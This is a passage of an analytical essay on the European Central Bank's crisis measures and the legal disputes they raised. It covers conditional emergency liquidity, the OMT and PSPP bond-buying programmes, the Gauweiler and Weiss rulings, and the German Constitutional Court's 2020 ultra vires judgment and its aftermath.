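In its defence, the ECB argues that it may support only solvent banks and must protect the whole currency area. The national central bank bears the losses on emergency liquidity assistance (ELA), but other countries can still be exposed. If depositors move their money from Greek banks to German ones, the Bank of Greece ends up owing the same amount to the rest of the Eurosystem. Had Greece left the euro and failed to pay, the other central banks would have shared the loss. Unlimited lending to doubtful banks would therefore have put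 other countries' public money at risk without a vote in their parliaments. The ECB would have affected how losses were distributed whether it continued the loans or stopped them.

This explains why the bank set conditions, but it does not justify all of them. Capital and guarantees protect a lender, but wage bargaining and the privatisation of local services have little to do with whether a central bank is repaid. Högenauer and Mendes suggest changing the treaties so that governments could regularly revise the ECB's mandate. That might have settled whether the bank could make such demands, but creditor governments would have had a say in the decision.

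Whether the ECB coerced the debtor states depends partly on what support their banks qualified for. If the banks were insolvent, the ECB was offering temporary support that its rules did not allow, and a government had little reason to object to the conditions. If the banks were solvent, the ECB was threatening to withhold support for which they qualified. The ECB made the decisive judgement about solvency in private, either on its own or by accepting a national central bank's assessment.

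The written record shows that the ECB made emergency liquidity assistance (ELA) conditional on government decisions in Ireland and Cyprus. For Italy, it shows only that the ECB asked for reforms and announced bond purchases two days later. The freeze of the ELA ceiling for Greek banks put pressure on the government, but the published documents do not reveal whether the Governing Council intended this. They also cannot show what any of the four governments would have done if the ECB had acted differently, since all of them were losing investors' confidence or had already lost it. The Governing Council's minutes and votes might clarify its intentions.

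## Was the ECB allowed to promise to buy the bonds of states in trouble?

In September 2012 the ECB offered to buy the bonds of euro countries that had entered a rescue programme, with no limit set in advance on the amount. It called the offer Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT). Markets calmed, and the ECB has never bought a bond under OMT. Thousands of Germans still challenged it in court, and both the German Constitutional Court and the Court of Justice had to consider where monetary policy ends.

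### Fear of a break-up

By 2012, investors in Spanish and Italian bonds had to consider which currency they would be repaid in, as well as the usual risk of default. Suppose an investor saw a 5% chance that Spain would leave the euro within a year and repay its debts in a new currency worth 30% less. The expected loss would be 1.5% of the loan, so the investor would want about 1.5 percentage points of extra interest. Paying that interest strains the government's budget, so the fear of an exit can make one more likely.

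The ECB's key interest rates apply to the whole euro area, but they reach households and firms through banks. A government's borrowing costs influence what everyone else in the country pays to borrow. Banks also hold many government bonds, and when those bonds lose value, the banks find it harder to get cash. Economists call the route from the key rates to the wider economy the transmission mechanism. The ECB argued that fear of a euro break-up had damaged this mechanism, so that its rate decisions had little effect in much of the euro area.

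On 26 July 2012 Mario Draghi told investors in London that the ECB would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The yield on Spain's ten-year bonds, the annual return investors demanded, had reached a record 7.6% and fell to 7% after he spoke, according to BBC News' *ECB will act to save euro, says Mario Draghi* (2012). Draghi also defended the ECB's authority to act, saying that if governments' high borrowing costs hampered the transmission of monetary policy, "they come within our mandate", as the Reuters journalists Milliken and Zaharia reported.

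### The offer of September 2012

The Governing Council approved the programme on 6 September, with only the Bundesbank's president, Jens Weidmann, voting against. The terms are in the ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012), a press release of about a page:

- The country had to be in a programme run by the European Stability Mechanism or its temporary predecessor, and to comply fully with the conditions. A precautionary credit line could be enough.
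- Purchases would focus on bonds with one to three years left to run.
- If the country could not repay in full, the ECB would rank equally with private creditors.
- The ECB would withdraw from the banking system as much money as its purchases put in.
- Purchases would end once they had achieved their purpose, or if the country broke its conditions.

A country that met the conditions still had no right to support, because the Governing Council kept "full discretion" over whether to buy.

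A 2014 ECB working paper estimated that the OMT announcements lowered Italian and Spanish two-year yields by about two percentage points and left German and French ones unchanged. Investors who believe that a central bank will buy bonds without limit have little reason to sell, so the bank may not have to buy any.

This was awkward for the ECB in court, where it had to show that the programme was limited. It told the German judges that about €524 billion of Spanish, Italian, Irish and Portuguese bonds were eligible in December 2012. It did not intend to buy them all, but for tactical reasons it would not publish the amount it had in mind.

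### Monetary or economic policy?

If OMT was monetary policy, the Governing Council could decide on it alone. If it was economic policy, it was mainly a matter for the member states, and the Bundestag would have had to approve any large German contribution.

The treaties do not define monetary policy, so in *Pringle* the Court of Justice had looked mainly at a measure's objective, and also at its instruments. It classified the European Stability Mechanism as economic policy because the mechanism was meant to keep the euro area as a whole stable. Any effect on the value of the currency was only indirect.

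OMT had features of both monetary and economic policy. Central banks routinely buy bonds from investors, and Article 18 of the Statute allows the ECB to do so. But lowering the borrowing costs of a government in difficulty is the job of a rescue fund. The European Stability Mechanism can also buy bonds from investors, and in *Pringle* the Court had treated such purchases as economic policy.

### The reference from Karlsruhe

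The plaintiffs included the conservative politician Peter Gauweiler, the parliamentary group of the party Die Linke and a group of 11,693 citizens. The individuals relied on the right to vote, as the Maastricht judgment of 1993 had interpreted it. They complained that the German government and the Bundestag had done nothing to stop the ECB, and they wanted to keep the Bundesbank from taking part in any bond purchases.

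On 14 January 2014 the German Constitutional Court suspended the case and sent questions to the Court of Justice. It had never done this before, as the German think tank Stiftung Marktwirtschaft (2016) notes. The German court had little choice, because its own case law required it to give the Court of Justice an opportunity to rule before it could declare an EU act ultra vires. The breach also had to be manifest and shift powers significantly from the member states to the EU.

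In the order, the Federal Constitutional Court concluded that OMT was probably economic policy. It relied heavily on the Bundesbank, which had argued that high yields reflected doubts about a government's finances and that nobody could separate the justified part of a yield from the irrational part. The treaties rely on such differences in borrowing costs to discipline governments. The ECB would also buy only selected countries' bonds, whereas its interest rates apply to every euro country. It would do much the same work as the rescue fund, without the parliamentary control, and could multiply the help that governments had agreed to give.

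The Bundesbank also argued that repairing transmission could hardly be the programme's real purpose, an objection that is hard to answer. The ECB planned to stop buying a country's bonds if the country broke the conditions of its rescue, even though transmission would be just as damaged afterwards.

The judges also suspected that the bond purchases would get around the ban on monetary financing. If investors know that the ECB will soon buy a bond from them, they can buy it from the government at little risk, and the result is much the same as if the ECB had bought it directly. The ECB might also hold bonds until they matured, or lose money if other creditors voted to reduce a country's debt. The judges did not accept damaged transmission as a justification, because it accompanies almost every government debt crisis. If it justified bond purchases, they reasoned, the ECB could rescue any government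 whose credit deteriorated, and little would remain of the ban.

The order left the Court of Justice a way to avoid a conflict. Under the order, OMT might be acceptable if the ECB could not buy unlimited amounts of bonds, did not take part in debt reductions and interfered as little as possible with market prices.

### The two dissents

Two of the eight judges thought the court should have dismissed the complaints without examining OMT. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff argued that no legal rule told the government or the Bundestag how to respond if the ECB exceeded its powers. They could do anything from expressing disapproval to leaving the monetary union, and the choice was political. She called it "an anomaly of questionable democratic character" for a few German judges to make a decision with incalculable consequences for the whole euro area. She also thought that a court that doubted its competence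 should not review the measure, because a lenient review tends to end in a kind of approval.

Michael Gerhardt objected that the majority of judges was giving every voter a general right to have the law enforced. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's summary, *Principal proceedings ESM/ECB* (2014), he also doubted that monetary and economic policy could be strictly separated, or that the ECB had clearly overstepped its powers. The Bundestag could have criticised OMT or threatened to sue, and he thought its failure to do so reflected the parliamentary majority's choice of policy rather than a lack of democracy.

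The court's majority had a reasonable answer to Gerhardt. Transferring powers to the EU requires a formal vote in both houses of the German parliament. If a parliamentary majority could approve a transfer by staying silent, voters would lose that protection. Lübbe-Wolff's objection is stronger, because it applies even if the ECB did exceed its powers. But it does not rule out review by the Court of Justice, and she noted that the limits for national and transnational courts may differ.

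### The *Gauweiler* judgment

Eight governments, the European Parliament, the Commission and the ECB argued that the Court of Justice should not answer some or all of the questions. Many pointed out that the ECB had issued only a press release, which had no legal effects. The Court answered because German law lets people seek protection before a threatened breach occurs. If it had waited for the ECB to buy bonds, it would never have reviewed OMT. Italy objected that the German judges did not consider themselves bound by the answer. The Court replied that its rulings bind the national court that requests them.

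In *Gauweiler and Others*, decided on 16 June 2015, the Court of Justice of the European Union approved the programme. The Court took the programme's objectives from the ECB's press release, which named the proper transmission of monetary policy and a single monetary policy for the whole euro area. It held that these objectives were monetary and that buying bonds from investors was a monetary instrument. The programme remained monetary policy even if it also contributed indirectly to the stability of the euro area. The same purchases could therefore be economic policy when the rescue fund made them and monetary policy when the ECB did, because the two bodies had different objectives, a difference the Court called "decisive".

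It also answered the argument about conditions, reasoning that without them a government could use the ECB's support to escape the reforms it had promised, and monetary policy would undermine economic policy. This explains why the ECB would want conditions, but not why it would leave monetary transmission damaged in a country that failed to meet them. The best reply is that a central bank can pursue a monetary aim without putting it above every other concern.

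The Court then asked whether OMT was proportionate. Because the ECB had to make forecasts and technical choices, the judges gave it broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors. But the ECB had to examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially, and give adequate reasons. The judges did not treat other experts' disagreement as proof of an error, since monetary policy is usually controversial.

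The programme passed this standard easily. It was suitable, because purchases could reduce excessive yields by dispelling unjustified fears of a break-up. Nobody in the case disputed the ECB's claim that the announcement alone had been enough to achieve this. The programme did not go manifestly beyond what was necessary, because it covered only short-dated bonds of a few countries and would end once it had achieved its aims. The Court dealt with the balance of costs and benefits in one sentence, saying that the ECB had weighed the various interests but not what they were. Such brief treatment became a much bigger problem in the German court's 2020 ruling on another bond-buying programme.

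The Court agreed with the German judges that the ECB may not use indirect means to get around Article 123's ban on monetary financing. Purchases from investors would break the ban if buyers of new bonds could be certain that the ECB would later buy the bonds from them, or if the programme weakened governments' incentive to run sound budgets. The ECB had assured the Court that it would wait a minimum period after a bond was issued before buying it, and would not announce its purchases or their volume beforehand. It would buy only the bonds of countries that could borrow in the markets again, and could sell them at any time. The Court found these safeguards sufficient.

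### Conditional acceptance

On 21 June 2016, the German Constitutional Court dismissed the complaints but set six conditions for the Bundesbank's participation in OMT. It attributed all six to the Court of Justice (Federal Constitutional Court, 2016), although some go further than that court's judgment did.

| Issue | German court's objection, 2014 | Court of Justice, 2015 | German court's condition, 2016 |
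|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | No limit | Limited in practice, so no figure needed in advance | Limited from the outset |
| Gap between issue and purchase | None specified | Minimum period | Minimum period, defined from the outset |
| Announcements | Encourage investors to buy new bonds | No advance notice of purchases or volume | No announcement of purchases |
| Default risk | No minimum credit rating | Only countries with market access | Only countries with market access |
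| Holding bonds to maturity | Takes bonds off the market | Allowed if the objectives require it | Only in exceptional cases |
| Debt reduction | Finances the government | A normal risk of buying bonds | None |

The sixth condition requires the central banks to limit or stop purchases, and to sell the bonds, once the intervention is no longer necessary. The German judges obtained much of the restrictive reading they had suggested in 2014 by turning features that the Court of Justice had described into conditions. They could impose this reading only on the Bundesbank, not on the ECB. They also told the government and the Bundestag to watch for risks to the federal budget if the ECB ever used the programme.

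The German judges accepted the Court of Justice's ruling on OMT but objected to its reasoning. According to *More distance of the Federal Constitutional Court to the ECJ's reasoning*, a statement from the Frankfurt research institute IMFS, they criticised the Court of Justice for taking the ECB's stated objective at face value, without examining the facts behind it or the evidence that pointed to another aim. But under their own case law they could reject OMT only if it "manifestly" exceeded the ECB's powers, and they found that it did not, as Niepelt reports in *OMT Does Not Manifestly Exceed ECB Competences*.

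### Can an objective limit the institution that states it?

In London, Draghi promised to preserve the euro. Six weeks later, the ECB instead described the programme's aim in a press release as protecting the transmission of monetary policy. The German judges cited the speech in 2014 and held that keeping the euro area together was a task for the member states, while the Court of Justice relied on the aim stated in the press release. The two aims are compatible, because the ECB said that fear of a break-up was damaging transmission. But only the second clearly put the programme within the ECB's mandate, and the ECB chose to publish that one.

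A test that starts from the stated objective therefore excludes little by itself. Almost any measure that affects interest rates has some plausible connection with monetary policy transmission or price stability, which the ECB's lawyers could cite. The test would exclude a programme that the ECB openly justified by a country's need for cheaper credit, but the bank is unlikely to give that justification.

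The stated objective matters more as a limit on what the ECB may do next. The ECB justified OMT by damaged transmission, so it could not lawfully keep buying bonds after the damage was repaired. The Court also expressly ruled out using the programme to give every government the same borrowing costs regardless of its finances. How strictly these limits bind the ECB depends on how closely judges examine its reasons. In *Gauweiler* they did not ask how much of the extra yield came from fear of a break-up, although the whole argument depended on that fear being unjustified and accounting for a substantial part of the extra yield. They accepted a short press release and draft legal acts as an adequate statement of reasons.

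The German court wanted judges to determine a measure's immediate objective for themselves. That test is harder to evade, but it requires judges to settle disputes between economists. In 2014 the judges sided with the Bundesbank, whose president had been outvoted on the Governing Council. If courts did this regularly, a national central bank that lost a vote there could hope to prevail in court instead. A more modest remedy would be to make the ECB publish its estimate of the damage, the alternatives it had rejected and the evidence that would lead it to stop. Judges could check whether it had done so without having to choose a monetary policy themselves.

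The safeguards against monetary financing are better limits, because they apply whatever the ECB says it is trying to achieve. A court can establish whether a country had market access and how many days passed before the ECB bought a bond. Outsiders would have found the waiting period harder to check, since the ECB intended to keep its exact length secret.

The treaties did not specify what the ECB should do if investors panicked about the survival of the currency. De Boer and van 't Klooster argue that courts in such a case either accept the bank's choice or substitute their own, although judges are no more accountable to voters than central bankers are. Neither approach supplies the missing political decision. In *Gauweiler*, the Court accepted the bank's choice. It found only that OMT was within the wide discretion it allows experts, but the ECB could now cite a judgment in the programme's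 favour, much as Lübbe-Wolff had feared.

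## Why did the German Constitutional Court rule against the ECB in 2020?

The ECB never bought a bond under OMT, but from March 2015 the Eurosystem bought government bonds on a large scale under the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP). On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court held that the ECB had acted beyond its powers (ultra vires) because it had not shown that it had weighed the programme's economic side effects against its benefits. To do so, the court had to set aside a Court of Justice ruling upholding PSPP. It had claimed the power to reject EU acts since its Maastricht judgment of 1993 but had never used it before.

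### How PSPP worked

In early 2015 inflation was far below the ECB's aim at the time of below but close to 2%. The bank saw a risk of deflation, a lasting fall in prices that can lead people to postpone spending. Its key interest rates were already about as low as it thought they could go, and its purchases of private assets had not done enough. It therefore decided to buy government bonds as well.

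Large purchases push up the price of bonds, which lowers the return on them. Investors who have sold their bonds look for better returns elsewhere, such as in company bonds or loans, so borrowing becomes cheaper for firms and households too. Firms and households then spend more, and the extra demand raises prices. The ECB gave this reasoning in its decision of 4 March 2015, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018). The ECB also called PSPP "a proportionate measure" in that decision, but its reasons concerned inflation, lending and the limits of its other tools.

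The ECB first planned to buy €60 billion of assets a month until September 2016, a total that included some smaller programmes for private assets. It raised the pace to €80 billion in April 2016, later cut it in steps to €15 billion, and stopped adding to its holdings at the end of 2018, though it kept replacing bonds that matured. In November 2019 it resumed adding to its holdings at €20 billion a month. By 8 November 2019, purchases under the PSPP alone had reached €2,088.1 billion, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020).

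Unlike OMT, PSPP was meant to ease credit throughout the euro area, and its rules made it difficult to favour one government:

- The national central banks divided their purchases according to their shares in the ECB's capital, and each bought its own country's bonds. The Bundesbank's share was 26.4% from January 2019.
- The Eurosystem could hold no more than 33% of any one bond issue, or of any one government's outstanding bonds. The limit per issue had originally been 25%.
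- Bonds needed at least the lowest investment-grade credit rating, with a possible exception for countries in a rescue programme.
- As planned for OMT, the central banks had to wait for an undisclosed period after a government issued a bond before they could buy it.
- Each national central bank bore any losses on its own government's bonds. The Eurosystem shared losses on only 20% of the purchases.

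### The *Weiss* ruling

Several groups of Germans, one of them with more than 1,700 members, filed constitutional complaints against PSPP. In July 2017 the German Constitutional Court again suspended its proceedings and asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether the programme's strong effects on the economy made it disproportionate. The German court also argued that the ECB could not dismiss an effect as indirect if the bank had foreseen and accepted it and the effect was about as important as the monetary aim.

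Fifteen judges of the Court of Justice gave their answer in *Weiss* on 11 December 2018, finding nothing that affected the programme's validity. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (2018) summarises their reasoning. As in *Gauweiler*, they first considered the programme's objective and instrument. Raising inflation towards the target was a monetary objective, and the Statute allows the ECB to buy bonds in the markets. The programme's foreseeable economic effects did not change this, because a central bank can influence inflation only by influencing the economy, and the ECB could not do its job if it had to avoid every measure with such effects.

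The Court then reviewed proportionality, again looking only for a "manifest error of assessment", meaning an obvious mistake rather than a choice the judges would have made differently.

PSPP passed easily. It was suitable, because inflation was too low and studies and the experience of other central banks suggested that bond purchases could raise it. It was necessary, because the ECB had already cut interest rates and bought private assets, and the judges saw no sign that a smaller or shorter programme would have worked as well. They also accepted that the ECB had weighed the interests involved and had prevented manifestly disproportionate disadvantages. The only disadvantage they discussed in detail was the risk that the central banks would lose money on the bonds.

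### When the German court may refuse to follow

A ruling of the Court of Justice normally binds the court that asked for it. The German judges allow exceptions because, in their view, EU law applies in Germany through the German parliament's approval of the treaties. Article 19 TEU gives the Court of Justice the task of interpreting those treaties, and parliament's approval covers any interpretation the Court reaches by recognised legal methods, even a mistaken one. That approval does not cover a ruling that is "not comprehensible and must thus be considered arbitrary from an objective perspective", in the words of the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020).

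This threshold is high because the German court must respect a Court of Justice ruling even if weighty arguments speak against it, and must allow that court a margin of error. As in the OMT case, a breach also had to be manifest and structurally significant. The judges wanted such review to be possible but rare, reasoning that EU law would no longer be uniform if every national court could decide on the validity of EU acts, but that EU institutions could expand their own powers by interpreting the treaties generously if no national court could do so.

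The judges added that a breach can be manifest even if lawyers disagree about it and finding it takes careful reasoning. This makes the threshold less reliable, because it becomes hard to tell a manifest error from one the judges merely feel certain about.

### Why the judges called *Weiss* incomprehensible

In *Weiss*, the Court of Justice had observed that the treaties do not separate monetary from economic policy absolutely. The German judges replied that a court that interprets the ECB's powers so broadly must compensate by applying a serious proportionality test. Otherwise, they reasoned, nothing would stop the bank from making economic policy, which belongs to the member states.

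They found no such test in *Weiss*. In their view, the Court of Justice had again taken the ECB's stated aim at face value. It had asked whether PSPP was suitable and necessary for raising inflation, but had not weighed the effects on savers, house prices or public budgets against the benefits. On this reasoning, the ECB could choose a measure with slight benefits and severe side effects, as long as it cited its inflation target and used an instrument that the Statute provides. They also thought that the manifest error standard, combined with the ECB's wide discretion, let the bank extend its powers little by little and led to "a continual erosion of Member State competences".

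The judges also accused the Court of Justice of contradicting its own practice. The Court considers actual effects when it examines whether a rule discriminates indirectly or restricts trade between member states. It does the same in cases about state aid and about the EU's power to pass laws for the single market.

This comparison is weaker than it appears because many of the examples concern national measures, which the Court of Justice has always reviewed more strictly than the complex economic decisions of EU institutions. The German judges acknowledged that the Court generally does not examine the final balance of benefits and harms, and that its lenient standard "may well be in line with traditional case-law" in other fields. *Weiss* was therefore a fairly typical ruling, which makes it hard to call arbitrary.

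The judges considered the breach structurally significant because the line between monetary and economic policy separates the decisions of the independent ECB from those of governments and parliaments, which answer to voters. The ECB could lawfully make economic policy as well only if the member states amended the treaties and the German parliament agreed.

### The missing balance

Having set *Weiss* aside on this point, the German judges reviewed the ECB's decisions themselves. They accepted the aim of raising inflation and, despite some doubts, PSPP's suitability for achieving it. But in the ECB's decisions, press releases and public statements they found no sign that the bank had weighed the programme's economic effects, which they described as follows:

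- **Public budgets.** Governments can borrow more cheaply, which may tempt them to postpone reforms and spending cuts. The effect can resemble a loan from the euro countries' rescue fund.
- **Banks.** The Eurosystem takes large quantities of government bonds, including risky ones, off the banks' hands. This improves the banks' finances and credit ratings.
- **Households.** Savings and private pensions earn less, and house and share prices may rise to levels that cannot last.
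- **Weak firms.** Cheap credit keeps companies in business that would otherwise fail.
- **The Eurosystem.** The larger the programme becomes, the harder it is to end without endangering the monetary union, and the more the central banks depend on what governments do.

The most disputed part of the judgment is its conclusion that the ECB exceeded its powers because it had not adequately explained its decision. A programme of more than €2 trillion inevitably affects both monetary and economic policy. The judges held that it stays within the ECB's powers only if its economic effects are proportionate to its monetary purpose. The bank had not shown that they were, and the judges treated this failure as a breach in itself.

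The judges left it to the ECB to decide how much weight each effect of PSPP deserved and required only that it not ignore them completely. They expected a more thorough assessment the longer the programme continued. They did not find that PSPP did more harm than good, and the ECB could carry on with it unchanged if it produced a convincing assessment.

### Why the judges found no monetary financing

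The complainants had also argued that PSPP financed governments and so violated Article 123. The judges tested the programme against the safeguards from *Gauweiler* and had serious doubts about several of them. The ECB announced its monthly volume in advance, almost never sold bonds before they matured, and had no plan for ending the programme. It refused to disclose the length of the waiting period even afterwards, so no court could check whether the central banks had observed it. At the hearing, the judges learned that traders assumed it lasted between five and 14 days.

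The judges nevertheless found no manifest breach, mainly because of two rules. The ECB had to divide purchases according to each national central bank's share of its capital, so it could not direct help to particular governments. The Eurosystem could also hold no more than 33% of each bond issue, which kept it from becoming any government's majority creditor and meant that investors could not be certain of selling a particular bond to a central bank.

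On Article 123, the German judges showed the restraint they had promised. They thought the Court of Justice had made several safeguards largely ineffective, but they accepted its conclusion because enough others remained. On proportionality, they believed the Court of Justice had left out the decisive step altogether, although it had done part of that step by considering the risk of losses. The two parts of *Weiss* therefore differed less than the German court's opposite conclusions suggest.

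The judges also considered what would happen if the Eurosystem later decided to share losses on government bonds. The Bundestag might then have to provide new capital for the Bundesbank because of decisions taken elsewhere, which would violate the unamendable core of the German constitution. The PSPP had no rule for sharing these losses, so it did not infringe the Bundestag's control of the budget.

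### Whom the court could order to act

The judgment contains no order to the ECB because German constitutional complaints can target only German public authorities. The judges therefore dismissed those that attacked the ECB's decisions or the *Weiss* ruling. The successful complainants had accused the German government and the Bundestag of failing to act. As in the OMT case, they relied on the right to vote, which the court interprets as obliging both bodies to make sure that the EU stays within the powers it has been given.

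The judges held, by seven votes to one, that the government and the Bundestag had violated this right by not challenging the lack of a proportionality assessment. Both now had to try to get the ECB to carry one out, by stating their legal view clearly to the bank or by taking other steps.

The Bundesbank is not one of the constitutional bodies with this duty, so the complaints about its inaction were inadmissible. But no German authority may take part in an ultra vires act. The Federal Constitutional Court therefore ruled that the Bundesbank would have to stop buying bonds under PSPP after a transitional period of at most three months, unless the Governing Council adopted a new decision showing "in a comprehensible and substantiated manner" that the programme's monetary aims were not disproportionate to its economic and fiscal effects. Without that decision, the Bundesbank would also have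 to sell the bonds it already held, possibly over a long period, under a plan coordinated with the Eurosystem.

This put the ECB under considerable pressure, because the Bundesbank made more than a quarter of the national central banks' purchases. Under the Statute, the Bundesbank must follow the ECB's instructions. After the three months, it might have had to break either EU law or German law.

### One effect under two tests

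The two courts differ over how closely to examine the ECB's judgement and over what the final weighing of costs and benefits requires.

| | Court of Justice, 2018 | German Constitutional Court, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Looks only for manifest errors | Fully reviews the limits of the mandate, but gives the ECB some leeway in judging effects |
| Suitability | Studies and other central banks' experience suffice | Accepted, with doubts |
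| Necessity | No sign that a milder measure would work as well | The ECB merely asserted this and did not say which burdens it had considered |
| Balance | No manifestly disproportionate disadvantages, with central bank losses as the main example | The ECB must identify the economic effects and weigh them against the monetary aim |
| Reasons | Need not cover every relevant point | Must show that the weighing took place |
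| Result | PSPP is valid | PSPP is ultra vires unless the ECB justifies it |

Suppose PSPP lowers the interest rate on a saver's €50,000 bank deposit by one percentage point, which costs the saver €500 a year. The Court of Justice would first find that this loss does not turn PSPP into economic policy, even though the ECB foresaw it, because monetary policy works partly by changing how much people save. When saving pays less, people have more reason to spend, which is what the ECB wants when inflation is too low.

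The Court would then ask whether the ECB was obviously wrong to expect the purchases to raise inflation, or to think that milder measures would not be enough. The €500 matters little for either question. At the last step, the saver could win only if the disadvantage were manifestly disproportionate. A moderate loss of interest would hardly qualify, and the Court did not discuss savers at that step in *Weiss*.

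The German court would accept that the purchases could raise inflation. It would then look for evidence that the ECB had weighed savers' losses against what the programme would achieve. The ECB might explain that persistently low inflation would lead to job losses, and that many savers also earn wages or have a mortgage. PSPP could continue if the explanation was comprehensible, although the saver would still lose €500 a year. If the ECB gave no explanation, the Bundesbank would have to withdraw, even from a programme that benefited most people.

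### The objections

Most early legal commentary was critical, and much of it focused on how the judges had used proportionality. Proportionality concerns how a power is used, not whether it exists, so critics concluded that a monetary measure with excessive side effects may be unlawful but is still monetary policy. If every disproportionate act were ultra vires, a national court could review almost anything the EU does.

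The German judges could reply that the Court of Justice had itself made proportionality a condition for a valid bond-buying programme. That is a good reason to examine PSPP's proportionality, but the German court claims the right to review only whether EU acts exceed the EU's powers, and an act can be invalid without exceeding them.

*Discours de la méthode* (2020), a commentary by a Munich lawyer, points out that the judges never discussed whether the duty to give reasons under EU law requires an institution to set out its whole weighing of effects. The three-month deadline also fits poorly with the finding of a structurally significant breach. If the ECB could cure the fault with one well-reasoned decision, the fault looks more like defective paperwork than a shift of power from the member states to the EU. The judges could also have sent the Court of Justice another question about the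 missing step before declaring its ruling arbitrary.

The threat to uniform EU law is more serious. An EU act is supposed to be valid in every member state or in none, but the German judgment deprived PSPP of its force only in Germany. If other constitutional courts applied their own versions of proportionality, the ECB might have to run a single monetary policy while different national central banks dropped out of different programmes. Governments that disliked a Court of Justice ruling on another subject could also call it incomprehensible. The German judges expected such conflicts to remain rare, but they cannot control how courts elsewhere use the precedent.

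Other critics feared that judges were starting to make monetary policy, and from a German point of view. The ten experts at the hearing in July 2019 all came from German institutions, and half represented banks or insurers. The ECB had answered written questions but chose not to attend. The judges mostly listed disadvantages that Germans often complained about, such as low returns on savings, and left out benefits such as more jobs and cheaper mortgages. A contributor to Just Money, a website about money and law, thought it "dangerous" to make the German government lobby the ECB on behalf of German savers, because this "cloaks German hegemony in the mantle of democracy".

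It is fair to criticize the court's list of economic effects as one-sided, but the judges did not choose a monetary policy. They mentioned effects on almost all citizens, including tenants and shareholders, and left the ECB to weigh them. They would come much closer to making policy if they later had to decide whether the ECB had given savers enough weight.

### The case for strict review

The German judges mainly argued that because voters cannot correct an independent central bank, someone else has to make sure that it stays within its mandate. This argument does not depend on the effects on savers. The ECB's independence lets it decide how to use its powers, but not how far they extend. In its Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP), the ECB set the inflation target, stated the programme's objective, chose the instrument and assessed the side effects. If courts intervene only when they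 see an obvious error, the bank largely decides for itself where its mandate ends.

The Court of Justice had similarly held earlier in 2018, in a case about a church employer, that judicial review would have no effect if, in cases of doubt, the organisation under review could decide whether it had met the legal criteria. The German judges saw no reason to treat the ECB differently.

Defenders of the judgment also question whether the Court of Justice should always have the last word on where the EU's powers end. Its authority over national courts is clear within those powers, but here the courts disagreed about their limits, and the Court of Justice is itself an EU institution. But the German court was not neutral either, because it was defending the powers of German institutions, including its own.

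The German court's complaint about the last step in *Weiss* is convincing. The Court of Justice should have asked the ECB what it had weighed and why it considered the result acceptable. But many judgments contain a weak step, and by its own standard the German court could reject *Weiss* only if the judgment was arbitrary and not just badly reasoned, which the judges did not show.

### An independent bank that must weigh economic policy

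In 1993 the German court accepted the ECB's independence as an exception to the democratic principle because the bank would concentrate on stable money. In 2020 the court criticised the bank for pursuing its inflation target "unconditionally" and required it to consider public debt, pensions, house prices and failing companies. Governments usually deal with these matters because people disagree about them. The Governing Council has no formula for deciding how much higher inflation must be to justify a saver's loss of €500, so it has to make a value judgement that no elected body can overrule.

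The judges acknowledged that the ECB has no mandate for economic or social policy, but argued that it can still take economic and social effects into account as a limit on its actions. On this view, the bank may not buy or sell bonds in order to help savers, but it may have to give up a purchase that would harm them too much. This distinction, though clear in theory, is hard to maintain. If the bank buys fewer bonds to protect savers, it favours them over people who would have gained from cheaper credit. It may also miss its inflation target, although price stability is supposed to come first.

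The judges believed that strict limits would protect the ECB's independence, because governments and interest groups have more reason to pressure a central bank with a broad mandate. But a duty to weigh the interests of savers, banks and borrowers gives each group an argument to use when lobbying the ECB.

The order to the German government and parliament was also hard to reconcile with Article 130. The judges, citing their earlier case law, saw no conflict. A government can ask the bank for an explanation without telling it what to decide, but this request came with a warning that the Bundesbank, the ECB's largest shareholder, would leave the programme if the answer was unsatisfactory.

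## How did the confrontation of 2020 end, and what did it change?

The German Constitutional Court had given the ECB until 5 August 2020 to show that it had weighed the economic side effects of PSPP. Otherwise the Bundesbank would have to leave the programme. On 8 May, three days after the judgment, the Court of Justice issued a statement in reply to journalists. It said that its preliminary rulings bind the national court that requests them, and that only it could rule an EU institution's act unlawful. The German economists Feld and Wieland (2020) recount in *The German Federal Constitutional Court Ruling and the European Central Bank's Strategy* that on 10 May Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, raised the possibility of legal action against Germany.

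If the ECB ignored the judgment, the Bundesbank, its largest shareholder, might stop participating in PSPP. But a new decision written for the German judges would have looked like an admission that a national court could override the Court of Justice. The National Law Review reported little enthusiasm for that in Brussels or Frankfurt.

### The settlement of summer 2020

The Governing Council met on 3 and 4 June, mainly to respond to the pandemic. It raised the limit on its newest bond-buying programme, the Pandemic Emergency Purchase Programme (PEPP), from €750 billion to €1,350 billion. It also decided to continue the older purchases, including PSPP, at €20 billion a month and to keep replacing bonds that matured.

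Before deciding, the members discussed the costs and benefits of such purchases, and the ECB published an account of the discussion on 25 June. They broadly agreed that the benefits had so far clearly outweighed the side effects, although members might weigh the two differently. According to the account, the side effects could grow, and the council should keep reassessing them.

At more than 10,000 words, this was the longest account the ECB had ever published, according to the central banking think tank OMFIF. It mentioned savers or savings nine times and was the first account to mention "zombie" lending, meaning loans that keep failing firms alive. The German judges had listed both subjects among the effects they considered neglected.

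The Bundesbank passed the unpublished documents to the German government. Its president, Jens Weidmann, had asked the ECB for permission to do so, and the Governing Council had agreed on 24 June. Lagarde (2020) conveyed the permission in a letter, *Disclosure of the ECB documents*, on condition that the government and, if necessary, the Bundestag kept the documents as confidential as the ECB's own rules require.

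OMFIF put the collection of documents at 300 pages. According to Mersch (2020), *In the spirit of European cooperation*, it included excerpts from Governing Council minutes and the ECB's submission to the Court of Justice on proportionality. The German authorities could also consult the ECB's answers to 43 questions from the German Constitutional Court. The judges had seen those answers before they ruled.

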